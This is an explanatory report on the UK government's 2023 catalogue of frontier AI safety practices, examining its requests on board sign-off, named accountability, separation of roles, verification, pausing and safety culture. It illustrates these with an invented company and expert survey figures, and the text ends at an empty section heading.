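# Governance and culture in the UK's 2023 "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety"

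## How the UK came to ask AI companies for their safety policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a catalogue of 42 safety practices for companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 27 October 2023, five days before the UK opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the same day, six companies published accounts of their safety policies, which the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had requested in September. A seventh company followed within days. The catalogue had no legal force. Most of its practices are technical, such as tests to run on a model or ways to prevent its theft, but some concern how a company runs itself, such as who approves its safety policy, who is accountable for a decision to release a model, and who checks their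 work.

### Terms

The catalogue defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The set of models this covers therefore changes as the technology advances. In the autumn of 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, uses the same definition but also allows some narrow systems, built for a single task, to count if their capabilities are dangerous enough. The catalogue is only for developers of general-purpose models.

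Internal governance consists of the bodies, roles and procedures a company uses to make, check and record decisions about risk, such as a board committee or a review that a model must pass before release. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if the explanation is poor. If a whole company or a committee is accountable, it may be hard to say afterwards whose decision it was. Named accountability avoids this by making an identified person accountable for a given decision.

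The term "safety culture" came into use in the nuclear industry after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The standard definition is from 1991, by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. Culture in this sense covers what written procedures do not settle. A company may have a rule that any engineer can halt a release, but whether colleagues thank or sideline an engineer who uses it just before a launch depends on the culture. An outsider will have trouble judging that from a policy document.

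### The White Paper and the July commitments

In March 2023 the government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new AI regulator and, initially, no new legislation. Existing regulators would each apply five common principles in their own fields, including "accountability and governance". Donelan later explained at the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), held in Washington on 13 November, that the government wanted regulation to be consistent because UK businesses often answer to several regulators and could otherwise receive conflicting messages. More than 400 individuals and organisations responded to the consultation, according to the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), and ministers delayed their reply so that it could take account of the summit.

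An approach of this kind governs AI at the point of use. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator can examine a system that scores borrowers, but neither has clear authority over the company that trained the general-purpose model underneath both. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made such companies much more important. Requesting their safety policies was one way to influence them without a new law, and the government presented the request as an application of the White Paper's flexible approach to the organisations with the highest risks. At Brookings, Donelan also justified the narrow focus on frontier AI, calling it "the missing piece of the puzzle" because other international efforts, including those of the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process, covered AI broadly and none dealt exclusively with the frontier.

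Much of the list of questions already existed, in Washington. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their models. Six of the catalogue's nine areas derive from those commitments:

- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults;
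- model reporting and information sharing;
- security controls, including protection of model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of the model;
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities;
- identifiers of AI-generated material;
- research on the risks that AI poses.

DSIT added the prevention and monitoring of misuse, data input controls and audits, and responsible capability scaling, which it put first on the list. Under responsible capability scaling, a company sets limits on risk in advance, ties particular safeguards to each limit, and pauses development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready.

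The main request on internal accountability falls under responsible capability scaling, one of the three new areas. In inherited areas such as red teaming and watermarking, the companies could report progress on promises they had made three months before, and several did. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) ties each step it describes to what the company had promised at the White House or soon after. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* likewise describes the company's contribution to the summit as an account of its progress, including work under the July commitments. The companies had promised much less at the White House about who internally should answer for a decision to train or release a dangerous model, so they had less progress to report on that request.

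### From the September letter to the summit

Donelan opened formal engagement for the summit in early September 2023, when the Prime Minister's representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and leading AI developers. The third of the government's five objectives for the summit was to identify "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". Asking the companies for their safety policies served that objective. Donelan wrote to them during September, and Google DeepMind's reply refers to "the questions in your letter".

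Anthropic answered first, as far as the published dates show. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers that the company sent in a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the public could read them. On 26 October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the risks of AI and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The catalogue and the first six company responses came out the next day.

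In its press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, DSIT said its aim was greater transparency and the sharing of best practice. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the research team that became the new institute, more cautiously called the companies' transparency "a first step towards providing assurance" that they were developing their systems responsibly. Assurance would also require evidence that the companies follow their policies, which their own descriptions of those policies do not provide.

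The summit took place on 1 and 2 November, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about frontier risks. On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading developers agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release, as the UK government recorded in the chair's summary. A week later, ministers told the UK Parliament that they had used the run-up to the summit to "work with and encourage" the companies to publish their policies. That description is fair, because the government asked for the policies and the companies were free to decline.

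The companies were responding to a letter. DSIT published its 42 practices on the same day as the first six responses, and at least one company had settled its text weeks earlier. It would therefore be a little unfair to assume that a company dodged a question whenever its response omits a practice, though the companies did know the headings.

### Seven areas or nine, six companies or seven

The published accounts disagree on two points of fact, one of which is how many areas the government asked about. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the Secretary of State had asked about its approach to "7 areas of safety and responsibility". The catalogue has nine, and the letter almost certainly did too. Anthropic describes its October answers as covering nine areas outlined by the government, and Microsoft wrote in its full response that the government had "requested information about nine areas of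 practice and investment". Google DeepMind's text also covers all nine, with vulnerability reporting and the monitoring of misuse under one heading. It adds a section called "AI for Good", which corresponds to the last of the July commitments, on using AI for society's greatest challenges.

The origin of the number seven is less clear. It may be a mistake, or the letter may have grouped its questions differently. There is slight evidence that the wording, at least, changed between September and October. OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind both have a section on "priority research and investment on societal, safety and security risks", where the catalogue has "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same long heading independently, so both probably took it from the letter. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because Google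 DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all covered the nine areas in their replies.

The second disagreement is about which companies took part. DSIT's press release names six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's index of company policies, also dated 27 October, adds Inflection, a start-up that was building a personal chatbot. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates Inflection's response (Inflection, 2023) to 30 October, three days after the press release. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, on 31 October, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res (2023), called the company "a late addition to the list" and left it out of his review for that reason. The press release was therefore correct when it was published, but the final count is seven. These were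 the same seven companies that had made the July commitments, with Google DeepMind answering for Google.

### Who wrote the catalogue, and what status it had

DSIT was the author, but it drew heavily on outsiders. The acknowledgements thank nine organisations for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices:

- research bodies on AI policy and risk: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the RAND Corporation;
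- the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI;
- the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release;
- the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing;
- the Future of Life Institute, which had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

Four academics from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI also contributed. Because its contributors were so varied, the catalogue mixes practices some companies had already adopted with proposals that existed only in research papers. DSIT acknowledged this and added that some of the measures might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

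The companies are not listed as contributors, but DSIT wrote that it had "shared the document with the frontier AI companies publishing safety policies ahead of publication". It did not give a date or say whether any company had asked for changes, so it is unclear whether this was a courtesy or a negotiation. Consulting the firms concerned is ordinary practice in British policymaking, and DSIT needed their knowledge of what was workable. Still, readers should not mistake the catalogue for a standard that outsiders drew up without the industry's knowledge. The press release also has a problem with independence, though a milder one. The one independent expert it quotes praising the new practices, Adam Leon Smith, came from the British Computer Society, which had helped with them.

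DSIT was explicit that the catalogue was optional. It intended the document as "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and said it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". The government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and the companies themselves would be "best placed to determine their applicability". DSIT also told readers to take their own legal advice before implementing anything in it. The wording of the practices also leaves companies discretion. Many begin with an imperative verb, such as "establish" or "commit", and then give examples of what this "may include" or "could" involve.

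The government had reasons for this caution besides wanting to please the industry. The science of testing models was new, DSIT said that best practice for frontier AI did not yet exist, and a fixed rule written in October 2023 might have become outdated. The government also worried about smaller firms, and stressed that it did not expect the many AI companies doing lower-risk work to consider such a wide range of measures.

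DSIT also described the catalogue as a guide to help readers of the companies' policies "to better understand what good policy might look like". This fits awkwardly with the idea of a menu from which companies may choose freely, because a policy that lacks something good policy contains has, on the face of it, fallen short. DSIT left readers to choose between the two descriptions. It also said that the catalogue would "need updating regularly", but the UK government's publication page for it records only the original release of 27 October 2023.

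## What the catalogue asked on accountability and internal governance

The UK government's main request on internal governance is the last of the catalogue's seven practices under responsible capability scaling, and it consists of five sentences and a cross-reference. DSIT asked companies for "robust and meaningful accountability mechanisms", effective risk governance, and a way for outsiders to check that a company follows its own scaling policy. It specifically suggested that the board approve the policy, that a named person be accountable for each key decision, and that companies separate roles within risk management. The remaining governance requests are in the other scaling practices and in the sections on reporting, security and misuse.

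### Board sign-off

If only the safety team has agreed to a scaling policy, a chief executive can drop it as soon as a pause would be expensive. Board sign-off is meant to make that harder, because directors can replace the chief executive. For sign-off to mean much, the directors would have to vote on a particular version of the policy and record the vote, rather than just hear a presentation.

DSIT suggested board sign-off for the policy but did not mention it for individual models, so a board could approve the policy once and then hear nothing about any release. It is also unclear whether the board should approve amendments, which matters because DSIT told companies elsewhere in the catalogue to keep refining their risk thresholds. It is not always obvious which board DSIT meant, because some companies, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind, are subsidiaries.

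Directors also need good information. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied a risk management model from finance and other industries to AI companies. He pointed out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what they are told by the executives they oversee. His remedy, which DSIT did not ask for, is an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board.

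More specific proposals were already available. In spring 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 practices for leading AI companies, and 51 of the experts replied. Of those who answered each question, 86% agreed that companies should have an independent internal audit team, 81% supported a permanent board committee on risk, and 79% supported a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management. The survey came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which later contributed to the catalogue. The results probably overstate support for the proposals somewhat, because the researchers chose people who already worked on AI safety and governance, about half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the statements were too general to provoke much disagreement.

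### Named accountability

Naming one person in advance makes it clear afterwards whose decision it was, and probably makes that person more careful. In an arrangement Schuett described, research leads or product managers are responsible for the risks of their own projects, and a single executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, is responsible for the risks of all projects. He advised against splitting the top job between executives because that can dilute responsibility.

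A company would meet the request if it drew up, in advance, a list of decisions with one person named for each. DSIT did not define "key decisions", but the introduction to its scaling section contains a plausible set: which models to develop, how secure they must be during development, whether and how to deploy them, which datasets to use, and what guidance and safeguards to provide. DSIT also did not say who the named person should answer to, or what should happen after a bad decision. If that person answers only to a chief executive who wanted the release, the arrangement adds little accountability.

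A company can require two people to sign off on a release and still name one of them as the person who has to explain it. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 84% of respondents agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions, such as moving a model into production.

### Separation of roles

DSIT described internal checks and balances as the most important part of risk governance but gave only one example, "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management". As in banking, people who gain from a product tend to underestimate its risks, so somebody else should check their judgement.

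In the model that Schuett adapted, the researchers and product managers who build a system also manage its risks day to day. A separate group of risk and legal specialists advises them, monitors them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a simpler standard to developers, taken from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It says a company should manage the testing of AI systems separately from their development, so that the testers can correct the course of development. A company does not meet this standard if its head of testing works for the executive who has promised customers a launch date.

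It is uncertain how well such arrangements work. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a German survey of 37 heads of internal audit, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett also listed known weaknesses. Risk specialists may sit too close to the people who make the profits, may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. The last weakness could be serious at an AI company, where the team that trained a model often understands it best.

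DSIT therefore had some reason not to prescribe a particular organisational structure, but the word "thoughtful" does not help a reader tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

### External verification

The seventh practice ends with a request for verification mechanisms to give outsiders more confidence that companies carry out their scaling policies "as intended". The wording closely follows METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a month before the catalogue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was then part of the Alignment Research Center, another of DSIT's contributors. METR asked, under the heading of accountability, how a developer ensures that it keeps its commitments, that key stakeholders can verify this, that third parties have opportunities to criticise, and that policy changes are neither rushed nor opaque.

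DSIT kept the request for verification and suggested elsewhere that companies may publish their thresholds for outside scrutiny. It left out the point about changes, a significant omission because a company that can quickly rewrite its policy can always claim to be following it.

This kind of verification differs from testing a model. An outside evaluator may find that a model can write working attack code, but that does not show whether the company then did what its policy required. DSIT gave detailed advice on evaluators, including that companies should give them enough time, let them fine-tune the model, and provide versions without safety mitigations. It gave no such advice on checking the company itself, and did not say who should do this, what records they could see, whether they could publish, or what should happen if they found a breach. Its summary of the scaling section mentions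 record-keeping and independent audits as examples, but the practice itself does not address them.

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, nevertheless rated verification highly. They counted 27 separate requests in DSIT's scaling section, and four researchers each picked six that they thought any scaling policy needed in order to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. Eight requests received at least two votes, including verification, preparing to pause, and informing government when a model meets a threshold. Board sign-off, named accountability and separated roles were not among the eight. The researchers may well have thought these useful too, since each had only six votes. But the vote probably understates their importance, because a commitment to pause depends on somebody having the authority to order one. The researchers also argued that outsiders should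 check individual test results as well as whether the company's testing methods are sound.

Schuett has argued that the high cost of pausing gives companies strong incentives to comply only superficially. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts this argument alongside proposals for third-party compliance reviews.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, argued that even a legal requirement to have a scaling policy should probably "remain rather abstract for now". This argument for leaving the details open is more persuasive for risk thresholds, which depended on the new science of testing, than for governance. Companies could decide who may stop a launch, and write it down, without any scientific advance.

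### Reports to government and the public

DSIT asked companies to update governments and other AI companies regularly on how they assess and reduce risk, including which teams and individuals are involved at each stage and whether third parties take part. It also asked them to describe to government how their internal governance works. It explained that outsiders may notice gaps that could lead a company to overlook a risk, for example if two teams each assume that the other is watching for cyber-attacks.

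A useful description would therefore say which body decides what. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored one company's framework at 25% for external reporting on governance. The framework set out a fairly clear process of planning, evaluating and mitigating, then deciding, but it said too little about the bodies involved. DSIT suggested publishing the description without sensitive details and updating it regularly, "for example, every 12 months", the only interval it attached to any governance request. It did not ask companies to report changes when they happen, so a company could dissolve its risk committee soon after one update and not mention it until the next.

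The request on incidents is broader. DSIT asked companies to report any compromise of their security, and any case in which an AI system causes or nearly causes substantial harm, whether or not they have deployed the system. Near-misses are valuable because they expose a weakness before it harms anyone. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 96% agreed that companies should report accidents and near-misses to governments and to each other. DSIT listed what a report could contain, including the dates, the harm, the models involved, the people responsible for the response, and how the company could have avoided the incident. It asked for incidents that point to more severe risks to be reported as soon as possible, but it set no deadline and did not define "substantial" harm.

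A company's lawyers might well object to such a report. Participants in a workshop accompanying the survey named liability as one obstacle to better practice, since a risk that a company has identified and disclosed could be used against it in court. DSIT suggested legal protection for outside researchers who report security flaws, but it did not suggest similar protection for companies that report on themselves.

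It was also unclear who would receive the reports. DSIT defined a "relevant government authority" as a national or intergovernmental body with an appropriate mandate, and acknowledged that such bodies might still be under development, as the UK's AI Safety Institute was.

DSIT wanted companies to share further information with government when they deployed a model, and a more limited version with the public. This could include the accountability and verification mechanisms in place and the "internal governance processes carried out". The phrase "carried out" suggests an account of what happened to the particular model, such as who approved its release, when, and on what evidence, rather than a general description of the company's committees. DSIT let companies withhold commercially sensitive information from the public but did not say how much detail the public version should keep. It suggested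 that a company could set up an independent panel of experts to oversee decisions about what to share.

### Pausing and withdrawing a model

DSIT asked companies to prepare to pause training, or to reduce access to a deployed model, if they reach a risk threshold without the mitigations they had committed to. By then, a company may have spent a great deal on the model and may have customers waiting. The preparations could include warning customers and making contingency plans for them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested looking at service-level agreements, the contracts that guarantee customers a certain quality of service. They also wanted companies to coordinate their pauses, because customers may otherwise move to a less responsible competitor.

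DSIT did not say who should be able to order or end a pause, and it did not discuss competition as a reason to carry on. METR, which did discuss competition, thought that a developer might in some scenarios continue despite the danger if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. This is a large loophole, but it at least obliges the developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its scaling is no longer safe.

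In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 92% of experts agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents at AI companies averaged 1.36, against 1.91 for academics and for people in civil society, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nate Soares, in *thoughts on the ai safety summit company policies*, was more worried about what would happen after a pause. He argued that somebody would also need a plan in case the leading companies said they could not proceed safely and small research groups were not far behind.

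DSIT's section on misuse is more specific about models already in use. It suggests that companies decide in advance who must approve withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, which kinds of misuse would justify this, and how quickly it should happen. It also recommends periodic rehearsals. The aim is to avoid arguing over who has the authority to act while the harm continues. A short written procedure with names or job titles and a time limit would be enough.

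These questions apply equally to a pause in training, but DSIT raised them only for misuse after deployment. It suggested that companies could draw here on the accountability mechanisms in their scaling policies. But the catalogue's scaling section covers approvals in less detail than its misuse section, so a company would find little guidance there. Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls access, which ends once the model's weights are public.

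### Board-level responsibility for security

DSIT told companies to "ensure board-level responsibility for protective security", meaning the physical, personnel and cyber measures that guard an organisation against threats such as theft and sabotage. This was part of its advice on insiders who misuse their access. It said the board should engage regularly with people across the business and have a firm understanding of the risks. Without the board's involvement, security can easily be left to a technical department that has no power to delay a project. A company could comply by giving one director responsibility for security and putting it on the board's agenda. DSIT did not say whether responsibility should rest with one director or the whole board.

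The instruction is noticeably firmer than the one on board approval of the scaling policy. The governance requests compare as follows.

| Request | DSIT's wording | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Board sign-off for the scaling policy | "may include" | None |
| Named individual accountability | "may include" | None |
| Separation of roles | "may include" | None |
| External verification | "Include" | None |
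| Telling government about a threshold | "Inform" | When a model meets it, and again before deployment |
| Naming the teams and individuals involved | "Include", with examples | Regular updates |
| Describing internal governance | "Share" | For example, every 12 months |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | "Report" | As soon as possible for more severe risks |
| Disclosing governance at deployment | "could include" | At the point of deployment |
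| Preparing to pause | "Prepare" | None |
| Approvals for withdrawing a model | "may be valuable to clarify" | The company chooses |
| Board responsibility for security | "Ensure" | None |

DSIT mostly used plain imperatives for what a company should tell outsiders and "may" for who should hold power inside it. The exception is security, where it used imperatives for internal responsibilities too. This is probably because the UK already had official guidance on protective security, which DSIT repeatedly referred to, but none on governing dangerous AI models. The catalogue was optional, so the difference in wording has no legal effect, but it affects how strictly a company's answer can be judged. A company that hasn't named who is accountable could still claim to have another "robust and meaningful" mechanism, while one whose board takes no responsibility for security has clearly not followed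 the advice.

### A model that crosses a cyber-attack threshold

In an invented example of how the requests would work together, a company called Larch is training a model. Its scaling policy sets a threshold for cyber-attacks. If the model breaks into a simulated corporate network without human help in at least 3 of 20 attempts, Larch must strengthen protection of the weights, filter out requests for help with attacks, and sell access only to verified customers. Larch's board approved the policy in January. The head of research is accountable for decisions about training, the head of product for decisions about release, and the testers work for a chief risk officer. In February Larch sent the government a description of all this, naming the teams and people involved.

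In June the testers try a partly trained version, and it succeeds 4 times out of 20. The head of research thinks two of the successes were due to a fault in the simulated network and asks for another round, in which the model succeeds twice. DSIT wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Here the observers disagree, and the catalogue gives no advice on whose view should prevail. An outside verifier might settle the disagreement, but DSIT did not say whether verifiers should be present at such moments or only check the files later.

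The chief risk officer decides to treat the threshold as met. Larch should now inform the government and include its proposed mitigations. The catalogue sets no deadline, so Larch could reasonably take three weeks to work out its proposals before it tells anyone. The catalogue also doesn't specify how the government should respond. The government can ask questions, but nothing in the catalogue gives it the power to stop the training.

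The new protection for the weights is not ready. DSIT told companies to prepare to pause in this situation, and the chief risk officer asks for a pause. The head of research, who is accountable for training decisions, refuses because a competitor is close behind, and the chief executive agrees. Separating the roles has given Larch an independent opinion, but the chief risk officer cannot overrule anyone. Schuett would give the chief risk officer a direct line to the board's risk committee. DSIT did not ask for one, so Larch's own rules determine whether the directors hear of the dispute.

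Suppose the board does hear of it and most members side with the chief executive. They vote to raise the threshold from 3 successes to 6, and training continues in full compliance with the new policy. DSIT had encouraged companies to refine their thresholds but set no conditions on when they may do so or who must agree. METR's request that changes be neither rushed nor opaque would be a reason to object to this vote. If the board instead orders a pause, the chief executive may still take another week to carry it out, since there is no time limit for that either. A company can write such rules for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later Anthropic policy requires the board and a separate trust to approve some decisions to proceed.

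In this case the board orders the pause, and training stops nine days after the test. By August the mitigations are in place and Larch assesses the remaining risk. DSIT suggested that a company might accept a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", without saying who should make that judgement. At Larch, that person is the head of product, who also has sales targets. Larch completes the training, informs the government again, and releases the model to a small group of customers before offering it more widely. The second notice has to come before deployment, but Larch could give it as late as the evening before. In its public report on the model, Larch states that it "completed its internal governance process". It includes the final test results but leaves out the argument in June, which DSIT had not clearly asked companies to disclose.

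In October criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. Larch had decided in advance that the manager on duty may withdraw the model within four hours, and had rehearsed this, so the manager withdraws it. Otherwise, the people who disagreed in June would have had to reach agreement again while patients were affected. Larch then reports the incident to the government as soon as it can. The June test result was probably not a reportable near-miss, because only a simulated network was at risk.

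The investigation also finds that an engineer tried to copy the model's weights in June, during the nine days in which training continued. Larch must also report this security incident if it follows the catalogue, and the directors have to answer for it because they are responsible for protective security. DSIT had not suggested that the directors should have any say in whether to continue training a model that had become more attractive to thieves.

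In November Larch abolishes the post of chief risk officer. The government need not learn of this until it receives the next yearly description in February. An outside auditor comes in December and can confirm that the filters work and that the weights are now better protected. The auditor also wants to know who kept the training going for those nine days, and why, but Larch took no minutes of its June meetings. Record-keeping is one of the examples that DSIT mentioned in its summary but left out of the practice itself.

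## What the catalogue asked on culture, and what it left out

The word "culture" appears only twice in the catalogue, once in advice on risk assessment and once in advice on security. None of the 42 practices is mainly about culture, although some of the advice on insiders depends on how staff behave towards each other. DSIT left out several familiar ways of protecting dissent and checking on management, some of which experts had recommended to AI companies only months before.

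### Three passages on culture

DSIT first mentioned culture in a list of things companies should consider when they assess risks. It recommended "creating a culture that takes seriously the significant uncertainty" behind predictions about frontier models, because reliable assessments are hard to produce.

The invented company Larch had good reason to follow this advice. Its threshold was 3 successful break-ins out of 20 attempts, and its model succeeded 4 times in one round and 2 in the next. A model with a true success rate of 15%, exactly at the threshold, would still score below 3 by chance in about two rounds out of five. The second round was therefore weak evidence that the model was below the threshold. A head of research who wants to carry on will be tempted to trust that result anyway, and Larch's written policy does nothing to prevent this. It would help if people at Larch habitually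 asked how much they can conclude from a test, and if nobody thought a colleague obstructive for asking.

DSIT didn't explain how a company could create such a habit. It did suggest procedures that would help, such as setting thresholds low enough to trigger action early and paying attention to worrying findings outside the planned tests. A company can write these procedures into a policy, but a policy can't ensure that managers listen to a worried tester.

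The second mention is in the security section, where DSIT called it "crucial to establish a positive security culture". It said leaders should set an example, and staff across a project should know enough about AI security to understand the consequences of their decisions. DSIT wanted companies to train senior leaders as well as developers and the people responsible for each system. Including leaders was sensible, since staff are unlikely to take a rule seriously if the chief executive is exempt from it.

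In the third passage, part of its advice on insiders, DSIT asked for "clear reporting procedures and escalation guidelines that are accessible, understood and consistently enforced", though it did not use the word "culture". This requires more than having a procedure, because staff must also know about it and managers must apply it to everyone. A company could check whether staff know the procedure by asking twenty employees whom they would tell about a concern.

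The surrounding advice covers screening employees and contractors, training them in security, and monitoring them throughout their careers for security problems or personal difficulties that might affect their work. DSIT was therefore probably thinking of reports about colleagues, such as an engineer who copies files at night. The same procedure may not work for an engineer who believes the company is about to release a dangerous model, especially if the security department answers to the executive who wants the release.

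### Security culture and safety culture

The nuclear industry has more experience than any AI company of running safety and security cultures side by side. INSAG's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the successor to the panel that defined safety culture in 1991, defines security culture the same way, replacing "safety" with "security". Safety staff worry about accidents from causes such as equipment failures, natural disasters and human mistakes, while security staff worry about people who intend to steal or sabotage and will try to get round whatever protection they find.

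At an AI company, a security culture mainly protects the model from people. Staff lock up the weights, question strangers and notice when a colleague behaves oddly. A safety culture mainly keeps the model from harming people, and it requires staff to doubt their own company's product, often when the company would prefer they didn't. An employee with perfect security habits could still fail to mention that the tests for dangerous capabilities are too easy.

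British guidance on security culture is mostly about outsiders and disloyal staff. CPNI's *Security Culture*, last updated in December 2020 by the government's former protective security agency, defines it as shared values that determine how people are expected to approach security, and recommends it as a defence against insider threats. According to the UK government's security website, staff who are willing to challenge others and report concerns also hinder malign insiders and hostile people scouting a site. Security culture and safety culture both need employees who speak up. A company that has taught its staff to report a suspicious visitor may find it easier to teach them to report a suspicious test result, but it still has to teach them to do so.

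Safety culture and security culture conflict most clearly over secrecy. INSAG said that only a small group should normally know about protective measures and weaknesses, in case the information reaches an adversary. In safety the general rule is transparency, because a plant that describes its accidents helps other plants avoid them. INSAG accepted that an operator may need to withhold a safety analysis that would show a terrorist how to cause serious damage, or publish some general security information to keep the public adequately informed. It wanted a single management structure at each site to be responsible for both safety and security, so that somebody has to settle such conflicts.

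If a tester at an AI company finds a way to make a model give useful help with a biological weapon, security may require limiting that knowledge to perhaps five people. But for safety, the team training the next model should know too, as should other companies with similar models and probably the government. DSIT addressed this conflict for information that leaves the company. It recommended giving full details to government, less to other companies and general summaries to the public, and warned against rules so strict that they cause "excessive opacity".

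The catalogue did not deal with secrecy inside the company. An employee may have no access to a worrying result, or may know about it but not be allowed to discuss it. DSIT's advice on insiders also gave a company no reason to distinguish between an employee who takes test results to a regulator and one who sells them to a competitor, since both would have misused their access. A company could follow the security advice carefully and make its staff more afraid to raise safety concerns.

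### What is missing

The catalogue never uses the terms "whistleblower", "internal audit", "chief risk officer" or "risk committee". DSIT also did not suggest linking pay to safety or measuring a company's culture, though it came closer to some of these six ideas than to others.

| Missing from the catalogue | Nearest request |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Legal safe harbour for security researchers who report vulnerabilities; open lines for feedback on product security, inside and outside the company |
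| An internal audit function | "Independent audits", as an example of external verification |
| A chief risk officer | Named individuals for key decisions |
| A board risk committee | Board sign-off for the scaling policy; board-level responsibility for security |
| Pay tied to safety | None |
| A measure of culture | Monitoring of individual employees for security problems |

The request for open lines of feedback comes closest to helping a worried employee because it covers people inside the company, but it concerns only product security.

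### What experts had already proposed

The main evidence that some of these ideas were available is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, almost six months before the catalogue came out. The researchers chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and added some experts from elsewhere. Respondents rated the 50 statements from −2 to 2 or answered "I don't know". They could skip 20 of them, so the number of answers varies.

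The table compares three practices that DSIT left out with two that it included in some form. DSIT asked companies to give the government high-level details of certain models before training them, and to tell it before deploying a model that had met a risk threshold.

| Statement in the survey | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean | In the catalogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an internal audit team | 51 | 86% | 6% | 1.29 | No |
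| Have a board risk committee | 37 | 81% | 5% | 1.39 | No |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 38 | 79% | 3% | 1.38 | No |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 51 | 78% | 10% | 1.06 | In similar form |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 73% | 10% | 0.90 | In similar form |

All three omitted practices had more support than the two that DSIT included, although support for a chief risk officer was only very slightly higher than for registering training runs. About a tenth of respondents answered "I don't know" on the risk committee and the chief risk officer, and excluding those answers raises agreement to 91% and 88%. Lack of expert support therefore doesn't explain why DSIT left the three practices out, though they were not among the most popular. Internal audit ranked 36th of the 50 by mean score, well behind testing for dangerous capabilities and assessing risks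 before deployment, which 98% supported and DSIT covered at length.

These figures deserve some caution. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole survey, less than half a minute per statement. The researchers did not specify when companies should adopt each practice, so somebody who agreed with internal audit may have meant immediately or in five years. Respondents at AI companies supported internal audit less strongly than academics did, with a mean of 1.12 against 1.73, although no difference between sectors on any single statement was statistically significant. A quarter of all respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the standard corporate approach to managing all of a company's risks together. Many AI safety experts evidently knew little about how ordinary large companies manage risk, which may help explain why the catalogue covers the subject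 so briefly.

The survey offers much weaker evidence on whistleblowers and culture. The researchers listed culture among the areas their 50 statements covered, but none of the statements is about how a company treats employees who disagree. When they asked what was missing, one respondent proposed adequate protection for whistleblowers, and one proposed a culture that encourages internal criticism, with an evaluation of whether the company is succeeding. Nobody else rated these suggestions, so their popularity is unknown. None of the 50 statements or 50 further suggestions mentions tying pay to safety.

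DSIT very probably knew about the survey. One of the catalogue's contributors produced it, and the respondents who agreed to be named include people at two other contributors, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The researchers also suggested using their findings to draft the regulations promised in the UK's White Paper.

### Three lines of defence

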